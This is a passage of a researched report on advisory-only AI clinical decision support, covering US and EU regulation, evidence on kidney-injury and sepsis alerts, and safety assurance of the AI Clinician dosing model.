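# Advisory-Only AI in Clinical Decision Support: Predicting Harm from Recommendations and Assuring Safety in Hospitals

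## Where US and European law separate advice from a regulated device

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient to help with a decision about care. In advisory-only operation, the software can show advice but cannot place an order, give a treatment or close a case, so a clinician must decide and act.

In the United States, advisory software can fall outside medical device regulation because a clinician can review and overrule it, but in the European Union that is rarely enough to exclude it. This difference determines whether anyone other than a tool's maker examined the evidence for it before a hospital started using it.

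### The four criteria of the Cures Act

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, has long treated software for diagnosis or treatment as a device, which can oblige the maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. Congress narrowed that reach in December 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and under that section decision support software is not a device if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

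1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
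4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Congress excluded software in the highest-risk class of devices from the exemption. It also let the health secretary end the exemption for a particular function, after notice and a comment period, if the secretary finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

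FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains how the agency reads the criteria and tells developers what it intends to enforce. Criterion 1 depends largely on what counts as a "pattern", because software that analyzes one is a device. The stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, as are hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. A single blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, and routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not make a pattern. Criterion 2 covers information whose relevance to care is supported by well-understood and accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed literature and clinical guidelines. A tool that addresses patients or caregivers does not meet Criterion 3, and FDA reads the criterion as also excluding a specific "output or directive". A list of options, even a ranked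 one, qualifies if the maker does not intend it to replace or direct the clinician's judgment.

### What independent review requires

Criterion 4 makes a clinician's ability to review the recommendation independently a legal test. FDA recommends that the developer state the intended use, users and patients, and identify the inputs, how to obtain them and what quality they need. The developer should also describe in plain language the algorithm's general method, the data used to develop and validate it, and the results of validation studies, including any groups in which performance varied or was not tested. The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether those patients resemble their own. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts of the case and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. Developers may take another approach if it equally allows independent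 review.

FDA's examples include two nearly identical tools that it classifies differently. One ranks approved chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks authorized depression treatments, both by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy tool is not a device, because the clinician receives the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings on the drug labels. The depression tool is a device because its maker does not supply the full reports or point to the best-matching studies. A third tool proposes follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. FDA still classifies it as a device because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the result.

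Criterion 4 concerns the maker's intent and the material the maker supplies, not how often clinicians actually review the recommendations. FDA adds only that some developers may need to run usability tests. A tool could meet the criterion even if its users accept every suggestion without reading it. A hospital therefore cannot infer the stop rate (the share of unsafe recommendations that clinicians reject before they reach the patient) from a product's exemption.

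### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised version on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), called this unusual for changes of this size.

The largest change concerns software that offers one solution instead of a list of options. In 2022 FDA treated such software as a device. It now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce device requirements, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The examples include a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, and one that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway.

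Lawyers have read this passage differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's client alert, says single-recommendation software can fall outside the device definition, which goes further than the text. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA never stated that such software meets Criterion 3. It has only chosen not to enforce device requirements against it, and it can reverse that choice. Covington, another law firm, adds that FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". That matters in the antibiotic example because several drugs would be suitable for many infections.

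FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. It deleted a sentence from the 2022 guidance that classed any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, and so as a device. A score that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test now falls under enforcement discretion, but a score that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. Gonzalez and Newberger found no indication of where FDA draws the line between those time horizons.

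FDA still does not exempt software for time-critical decisions from device regulation, but its reasoning has changed. In 2022 it relied on Criterion 3, and critics objected that the statute contains no limit on urgent uses. It now relies on Criterion 4, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington observes that developers still have no definition of "time critical".

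FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4. It defines the term as people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt came, and it holds that urgency makes the bias worse. The agency therefore considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently. Cooley objects that FDA supports all this with one aerospace paper from 2004, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. One paper is thin support, but the claim does not depend on it, because researchers have since tested automation bias on doctors directly, in experiments that a later section covers.

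FDA also relaxed what it expects makers to disclose. It now accepts a summary of the method at a level of detail that suits the user, and it advises makers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the user. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought the 2022 demands almost impossible to meet, interpret this as a request for less information.

The current version of FDA's guidance is a reissue dated 29 January 2026. Its revision history lists one minor correction, on two pages, which deletes a reference to time-critical decision-making to match the 6 January update. Gonzalez and Newberger had noted on 8 January that FDA had removed all but one mention of "time-critical" from its discussion of Criterion 3, and the reissue most likely removed the last one. The correction does not change which tools are regulated as devices, and FDA's closing examples still list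 urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

### Three invented tools

Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis dosing adviser. Every hour it reads the blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results of a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It then proposes a volume of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. It cannot place an order, but it is still a device on nearly every criterion. Its hourly readings form a pattern, a dose is a specific treatment output, and the decision is too urgent for anyone to study a validation report first. Enforcement discretion does not apply, because that policy covers only tools that meet the remaining criteria.

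The maker could avoid regulation only by building a different tool. FDA does not consider a tool to be a device if it interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids. But daily fluid recommendations are much less useful for a patient whose blood pressure is falling now.

An antibiotic guideline matcher has a stronger case for exemption. It takes the recorded diagnosis, allergies and latest kidney test, finds the matching passage in the hospital's prescribing guideline, and shows the drugs the guideline allows. FDA's standard examples of software that is not a device include matching patient information to guidelines and listing order options for adults with symptoms of pneumonia. The clinician can easily review the matcher's output by opening the guideline, checking its date and seeing which facts the software matched. If the maker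 has the software name only one drug, it no longer qualifies for the exemption and depends on enforcement discretion. It becomes a device if the maker adds analysis of spectroscopy data to identify the infection, or sells it for suspected meningitis in the emergency department, even with the same code.

The last tool is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, into which a doctor types a case and a question on any subject. Its regulatory status depends on the question, because a request for options produces a list, while a request for a dose produces something close to a directive. Doctors can also use the same tool for a routine clinic visit or a collapsing patient. A maker can state in the labeling that the tool is intended for non-urgent decisions, but the free-text format does not restrict users to them. FDA's guidance gives developers little help. It mentions "AI/ML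 techniques" once, in a list of methods a maker might disclose, and Covington notes that FDA does not address how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria.

### Whether a clinician can review the basis of an LLM's answer

Whether an LLM qualifies depends on what counts as the basis for its recommendation. If the basis is the computation that produced the recommendation, no LLM can qualify, because clinicians cannot usefully inspect the billions of numerical weights behind its output. A doctor can ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation is also generated text, and it may be medically sensible without accurately describing how the model reached the answer.

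FDA wants an adequate plain-language description of the underlying sources, however complex or proprietary the software, but does not require a trace of the computation. Yet it also faulted the mammogram tool because clinicians could not see the key variables that influenced the recommendation. Showing those variables requires identifying what caused the recommendation, which the maker of a statistical model with a dozen inputs can do exactly but the maker of an LLM can only approximate.

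If the basis means the evidence that supports the recommendation, a careful design can largely provide it. The developer can restrict the LLM to one subject, have it retrieve passages from named and dated guidelines, and show each passage beside the patient facts it used, with a note of what was missing. A doctor can then check that the passage exists, supports the advice, and fits the patient. This design is close to what FDA accepts in the chemotherapy tool.

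Such checking catches false statements far better than omissions. Every citation can be correct in an answer that leaves out a necessary test, and the doctor will find the omission only by working through the case alone, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. FDA also expects recommendations to be based on inputs that include all material information, but in a free-text tool the doctor chooses the inputs and may omit a material fact. A maker also cannot describe validation in the intended patients if the tool is intended for all patients.

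An LLM can therefore meet Criterion 4 if it covers a narrow subject, works from identifiable sources and supports decisions that are not urgent. A general question-answering LLM cannot meet the criterion in substance, regardless of its labeling.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the family of models that includes LLMs. In its announcement, the agency acknowledged that these devices may bring risks that older software does not (FDA, 2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA had never before set out a comprehensive approach to AI-enabled devices. The discussion paper is not yet such an approach. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that it is neither draft nor final guidance and poses 26 questions. In it, the FDA proposes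 sorting devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter. Comments closed on 19 October. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the LLM tools clinicians already consult have not passed through the FDA's device review.

### The dispute over the lighter rule

FDA's then commissioner, Martin Makary, presented the January changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that he also hoped they would attract investment in AI and wearable technology. Senator Bill Cassidy had already objected in April 2024 that the 2022 guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. If Congress exempted these tools, a regulator that reads the exemption narrowly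 keeps useful software from clinicians by using authority Congress had removed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework would delay patients' access to helpful tools and discourage investment.

The clinical argument is better than the economic one. Covington points out that under the 2022 reading, a developer had to offer a list of options to stay exempt, even where one treatment was plainly right. Adding worse options to a correct answer does not help the patient.

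Gonzalez and Newberger generally welcome the changes and think FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software, but they ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. Developers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the exemption criteria, so no FDA reviewer sees the validation before an exempt tool goes on sale.

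The exemption also gives up outside review of the software on the assumption that the clinician will review each recommendation. The 2026 guidance makes that review harder by letting makers give clinicians less detail and by tolerating tools that present only one answer, with no alternatives to compare. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes hundreds of comments on generative AI, some of them from provider groups. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports those groups' position that makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. If they are right, that undercuts the premise of Criterion 4.

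The lighter rule adds almost no risk for the guideline matcher, since a clinician can compare the advice with the guideline in a minute. It adds more for a risk score, because a doctor who reads that a patient has an 8 percent chance of a heart attack cannot tell by reflection whether the true figure is 3 or 20 percent. Only a validation study can show that, and for exempt tools the hospital itself has to ask for one.

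### Europe: advice is usually a device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) has no counterpart to Criterion 4. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in people, even if a clinician makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted the older law this way. In December 2017, in a case brought by the trade body Snitem and by Philips France, it held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it does not act in or on the human body. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug interaction warnings among its standard examples of software that is not a device.

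Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the regulation, sets the risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It rises to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upward, a notified body, an independent organization that national authorities designate, must assess whether the maker complies with the rules. EU guidance on Rule 11 gives some weight to whether software informs a decision or drives it. An advisory role can therefore lower a tool's class in the EU, whereas in the United States it can remove the tool from regulation.

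Rule 11's wording would put the sepsis adviser in one of the two highest classes, because a wrong dose can kill. The antibiotic matcher, exempt in the United States, would be at least class IIa because it processes an individual patient's data to guide treatment. A plain searchable copy of the same guideline would not be a device. The LLM's status depends on its maker's stated purpose. The regulation covers a model sold to doctors to help them treat patients, but not the same model offered as a general chatbot with no medical purpose.

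Classification under Rule 11 also matters under the EU's AI Act. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, a hospital or other organization that uses the system must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

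Under Criterion 4 in the United States, a clinician's ability to review the advice is a reason to waive regulation, whereas Article 14 in the EU requires it in addition to a conformity assessment. The word "effectively" in Article 14 is stronger than any in the Cures Act, but the article does not specify how many bad recommendations the overseers must catch.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The original date for AI in regulated products was 2 August 2027, but the EU postponed it in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 sets two new deadlines: 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, and August 2028. The later date applies to medical devices because they are high-risk as products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated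 in October 2026, also has the Act taking full effect in 2028. Annex III lists emergency triage systems, so a hospital should assume the December 2027 date for those.

The reform may also affect how device makers prove compliance. According to Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, the political agreement behind it aimed to remove double regulation, and medical devices are an obvious candidate because they fall under two sets of rules. A hospital should check the amended text before it signs a contract that relies on Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, presents the package as simplification that leaves the main provisions in place. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes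 mostly cosmetic and concludes that the EU has given itself more time. Until August 2028, a European hospital can ask to see a decision support device's certificate under Rule 11, but it cannot yet hold the maker to the Act's standard of effective oversight.

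## Hospital alerts for kidney injury and sepsis

An alert is the mildest form of clinical decision support because it notifies a clinician that a patient may have a condition and leaves the choice of tests and treatment to them. Studies of three alert systems in routine use suggest that alerts can still change which patients get attention, how much work staff have and what treatment follows. In one randomized trial, an alert may have caused deaths.

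### The kidney injury trial

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15 percent of hospital patients, and clinicians often miss it because it causes no symptoms. Many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service introduced automatic alerts, hoping that earlier recognition would improve care. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert at six Yale New Haven Health System hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island.

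The alert was rule-based and involved no machine learning. It fired when creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times its lowest level of the previous seven days.

The trial enrolled 6,030 adults between March 2018 and December 2019. When a clinician opened the record of a patient who met the rule, the software randomly assigned that patient to the alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared to everyone who could write orders for the patient. It returned each time they opened the record until they agreed or disagreed with it, which silenced it for 48 hours. The pop-up linked to a menu of blood tests, urine tests and kidney imaging. The researchers left intravenous fluids off the menu because they wanted only low-risk options. For patients in usual care, the software logged the alert without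 displaying it.

The alert did not improve outcomes overall. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe stage of kidney injury, compared with 20.9 percent of the usual care group (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). But the alert did change care. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4 percent of the alert group and 34.8 percent of the usual care group, although the menu did not offer fluids. They also tested urine and recorded the diagnosis more often in the alert group.

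At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 59 people in the alert group died (15.6 percent), compared with 33 in the usual-care group (8.6 percent). At the four teaching hospitals, the alert group had slightly fewer deaths, but the difference could be due to chance.

### How far to trust the excess deaths

Several facts suggest the harm was real. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (P=0.003). The death rate among similar patients at the non-teaching hospitals in the two years before the trial was also 8.6 percent, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low. The researchers had planned to report results by hospital, and they added a formal test for differences between hospitals before the alert went live at either non-teaching hospital.

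There are also good reasons to doubt this finding. The researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The finding rests on 92 deaths, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. When they adjusted for age, illness severity and other characteristics, the relative risk of death fell from 1.82 to 1.58, which suggests that somewhat sicker patients had been assigned to the alert group by chance. Across the whole trial, 8.9 percent of patients died in each group, so fewer deaths in the alert group at the other four hospitals offset the excess at these two. Any explanation that attributes the excess to the alerts must also account for that difference.

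Wilson and colleagues call these results hypothesis-generating and consider it premature to attribute them to non-teaching status. Yet they write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", a stronger claim than hypothesis-generating results can support. The trial is a reason for hospitals to check alerts for harm, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much harm to expect.

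The researchers did not find a cause for the deaths. They first suspected that extra fluid had overloaded patients' hearts and lungs, but fluids did not account for the deaths in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Neither did drug exposures, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who received the alert or the number of other alerts in the record. The researchers suggested other explanations but had not tested them. The pop-up may have distracted clinicians from more important problems, larger hospitals may have had better protection against errors such as wrong doses, or clinicians may have felt obliged to act, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit.

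The trial's oversight was poorly suited to finding this kind of harm. Ethics boards had waived patient consent because they judged the alert to be low-risk. An independent safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but always pooled across hospitals, which would have masked the deaths at two small sites.

The later paper *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts. Kidney injury progressed less often with alerts, and patients took fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, but they also had more specialist consultations and more dialysis. The rule in the Yale trial identified the condition correctly in nearly every patient, but doctors have no proven treatment for acute kidney injury in general, so it makes sense that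 even accurate alerts have had weak results.

### The Epic Sepsis Model on a ward

Sepsis is different because prompt antibiotics can save lives, but the best-known sepsis alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, had poor accuracy. Epic Systems, which sells the electronic health record that more than half of American hospitals use, released the model in 2018. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

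University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the model in 2021, based on 38,455 hospital stays. The university's summary, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, gives the model's area under the curve as 63 percent, compared with the 76 to 83 percent Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would achieve 50 percent. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after that point.

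*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, lists the test's other results: a sensitivity of 33 percent (the share of sepsis cases the model flagged), a specificity of 83 percent (the share of patients without sepsis it did not flag) and a positive predictive value of 12 percent (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis). About 7 percent of the stays involved sepsis. For a ward that admits 1,000 such patients, those rates give roughly the following counts.

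| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The model misses 47 of the 70 patients with sepsis and raises about seven false alarms for each true one. The absence of an alert also says little about whether a patient has sepsis, since it lowers the chance only from 7 percent to almost 6 percent. A nurse who is reassured when no alert appears may make the error of omission that FDA describes in its guidance.

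These figures count each patient once. If staff reassessed patients every time the score crossed the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic disputed the study. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's argument that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that a higher one would reduce false alarms for ward staff. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, however, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. Epic added that the alert would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Alerts matter most for these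 patients, but the model flagged 18 percent of all stays, or about 6,900, so staff would have had to assess some 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

Part of the problem was that the model's inputs included clinicians' own actions. The first version used antibiotic orders, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected infection. An alert that arrives after the doctor has acted interrupts them without adding information. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, cites an evaluation in which the model's accuracy was 87 percent over the whole stay, 63 percent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 percent on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

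Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations, which is from slightly worse than guessing to good. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Epic has pointed to a more favorable study from Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the system was associated with a 4 percent reduction in sepsis deaths. Because Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) looked only for an association, their Prisma study cannot separate the effect of the alert from the effects of other changes at the same time.

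### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new model outperformed the old one at every site. For patients it flagged correctly, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognizing sepsis, depending on the site.

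False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, which means three to seven false alarms for each true one. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold score needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. At Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model does not predict reliably that early.

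Even the improved accuracy may be slightly overstated. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. A false alarm that persuades a doctor to treat can therefore be counted as a correct prediction. They acknowledge this and note that sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which limits the likely size of the error. They did not measure whether the new model saves lives.

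The first version is still in use. Epic reported that more than 100 organizations had it in August 2025, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard even important alerts because there are so many of them. It can affect careful staff too. A nurse who has checked seven flagged patients and found nothing has good reason to spend less time on the eighth, even though that patient may have sepsis. The October 2026 commentary reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model's errors. If staff picked those alerts at random and the model flagged 33 of every 100 patients with sepsis, clinicians would notice the alerts for about four of those 100. Staff presumably choose better than that, but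 the calculation shows that a model's measured sensitivity is an upper limit on what its alerts can achieve.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts clinicians must handle in several ways. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, suggest careful thresholds, graded notifications and suppressing alerts while a team is already resuscitating the patient. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false. In another approach, Sepsis Watch, a rapid response nurse reviews the model's output first and contacts the treating team when necessary. Patients got antibiotics sooner after its introduction, but the hospital has to pay for the nurse's time.

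### TREWS and the problem of prompt responses

The most encouraging results on deaths from sepsis come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning alert that researchers at Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 30 patients whose alerts were confirmed in that time.

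That is far from certain, because nobody assigned patients to a prompt or late response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that a patient whose alert waited more than three hours may have had a small or overwhelmed care team, and would have fared worse with or without TREWS. Clinicians may also confirm a textbook case quickly but hesitate over someone with heart failure and ambiguous signs, who is more likely to die anyway. Statisticians call such distortion confounding. It arises when the reasons for a treatment or response also affect the outcome, and it can also make prompt responses look less useful than they are, because staff may rush to the sickest patients. The researchers adjusted for many factors, but they could adjust only for what the record contains, which rarely includes how busy a nurse was.

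All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the analysis compares fast responses with slow ones. It does not show what would have happened at those hospitals without TREWS. The Yale trial compared care with and without alerts for kidney injury. Patients were randomly assigned to the two groups, so staffing and severity of illness could differ between the groups only by chance.

Kidney alerts looked better in nonrandomized trials than in randomized ones. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial report, counts ten earlier nonrandomized trials, seven of which found better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomized trials were less favorable and raised the possibility of harm. TREWS has a better chance of a real effect than the kidney alerts did, because early treatment of sepsis works. But its 3.3-point figure is best read as an association, and a randomized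 trial could find a considerably smaller effect.

### Newer studies of sepsis and deterioration alerts

Randomized studies show that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes two. In one emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with a warning flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The alerts reduced the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 with standard care. The message to the pharmacist may explain much of the improvement, since it brought in a second person who could help get the drug to the patient sooner. At a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients with sepsis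 who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

Evidence on survival is harder to interpret. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study from May 2026, followed hospitals that began using an AI alert on general wards at different times. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 6.7 percent of patients died with the alert and 9.8 percent under standard care, and cardiac arrests on the ward were also less common with the alert. After adjustment, the risk of death was 22 percent lower. Yet clinicians did not start antibiotics or critical care significantly sooner after an alert. If the alert saved lives, it was probably through something other than faster treatment, such as closer observation. The hospitals may also have improved for unrelated reasons.

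*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19 percent lower risk of death. Kshatri argues that hospitals should judge alerts by their effect on care and track alert burden and overtreatment as well as speed of treatment.

Overtreatment is a particular concern in the United States, where a federal quality measure, SEP-1, requires antibiotics, blood tests and, for some patients, a set volume of fluid within strict time limits. If a hospital misses one element, the whole case counts as a failure. Nguyen and colleagues report criticism that this encourages unnecessary antibiotics, and fixed fluid volumes for patients whose hearts and lungs tolerate them badly. A sepsis alert can add to the pressure to treat, and most of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. Time to antibiotics improved in both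 randomized studies, but the researchers measured it only in patients with sepsis, so it gives no information about harm to patients flagged in error.

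## Safety limits on the AI Clinician's dosing advice for sepsis

Doctors treating sepsis must decide how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor to give. They differ widely on both, and researchers still debate the right balance. The AI Clinician, published in 2018 by a team led from Imperial College London, recommends a dose of each. In 2022 some of the same researchers defined four dangerous ways to use the two treatments, counted how often doctors used them and the model recommended them, and retrained the model to recommend them less often. The retrained model recommended them somewhat less often than doctors had used them, but nobody has yet shown that following its advice helps patients.

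### How the model learned its doses

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software to make a series of decisions. The software receives points for good outcomes and loses them for bad ones, and training shifts its choices toward those that earn the most points over the whole series. A chess program can learn this way by losing millions of games. Nobody can let a program experiment on patients like that, so Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used records of what doctors had already done. They built the model in six steps:

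1. They took 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis from a Boston teaching hospital and cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour blocks. Each block contained 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment given.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar readings. The model calls each group a state and treats all patients in the same state alike.
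3. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, from none to the highest quarter of doses in the records. That gave 25 possible combinations.
4. For each state and combination, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states in the next block. They dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
5. They set a reward of 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty of 100 points if not. Nothing in between earned or cost points.
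6. An algorithm then found the combination with the highest expected reward in each state.

The result, called a policy, is essentially a table with one recommended combination for each of the 750 states.

The researchers tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, while the policy recommended them 30 percent of the time. The policy's estimated value was 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to those the policy recommended.

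### AMLAS and the four hazards

None of this tested whether the policy ever recommended something plainly dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) set out to test that in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, citing the Yale kidney alert trial as a reason for concern. They used Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York.

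*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts with the harm a whole system could cause and works back to what its machine-learning component must do. It divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. In cancer screening, for example, the hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to patient harm, might be a missed tumor. The developer translates this hazard into acceptable rates of true and false positives for the model, considering how well human experts perform and how closely a clinician checks the output. Each stage produces evidence and a written argument. Together these form a safety case, which sets out why the component is acceptably safe for its intended use. A team that finds a failure at one stage returns to an earlier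 one.

Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous scenarios for the AI Clinician, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and doctors treating sepsis have traditionally aimed for at least 65 mm Hg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

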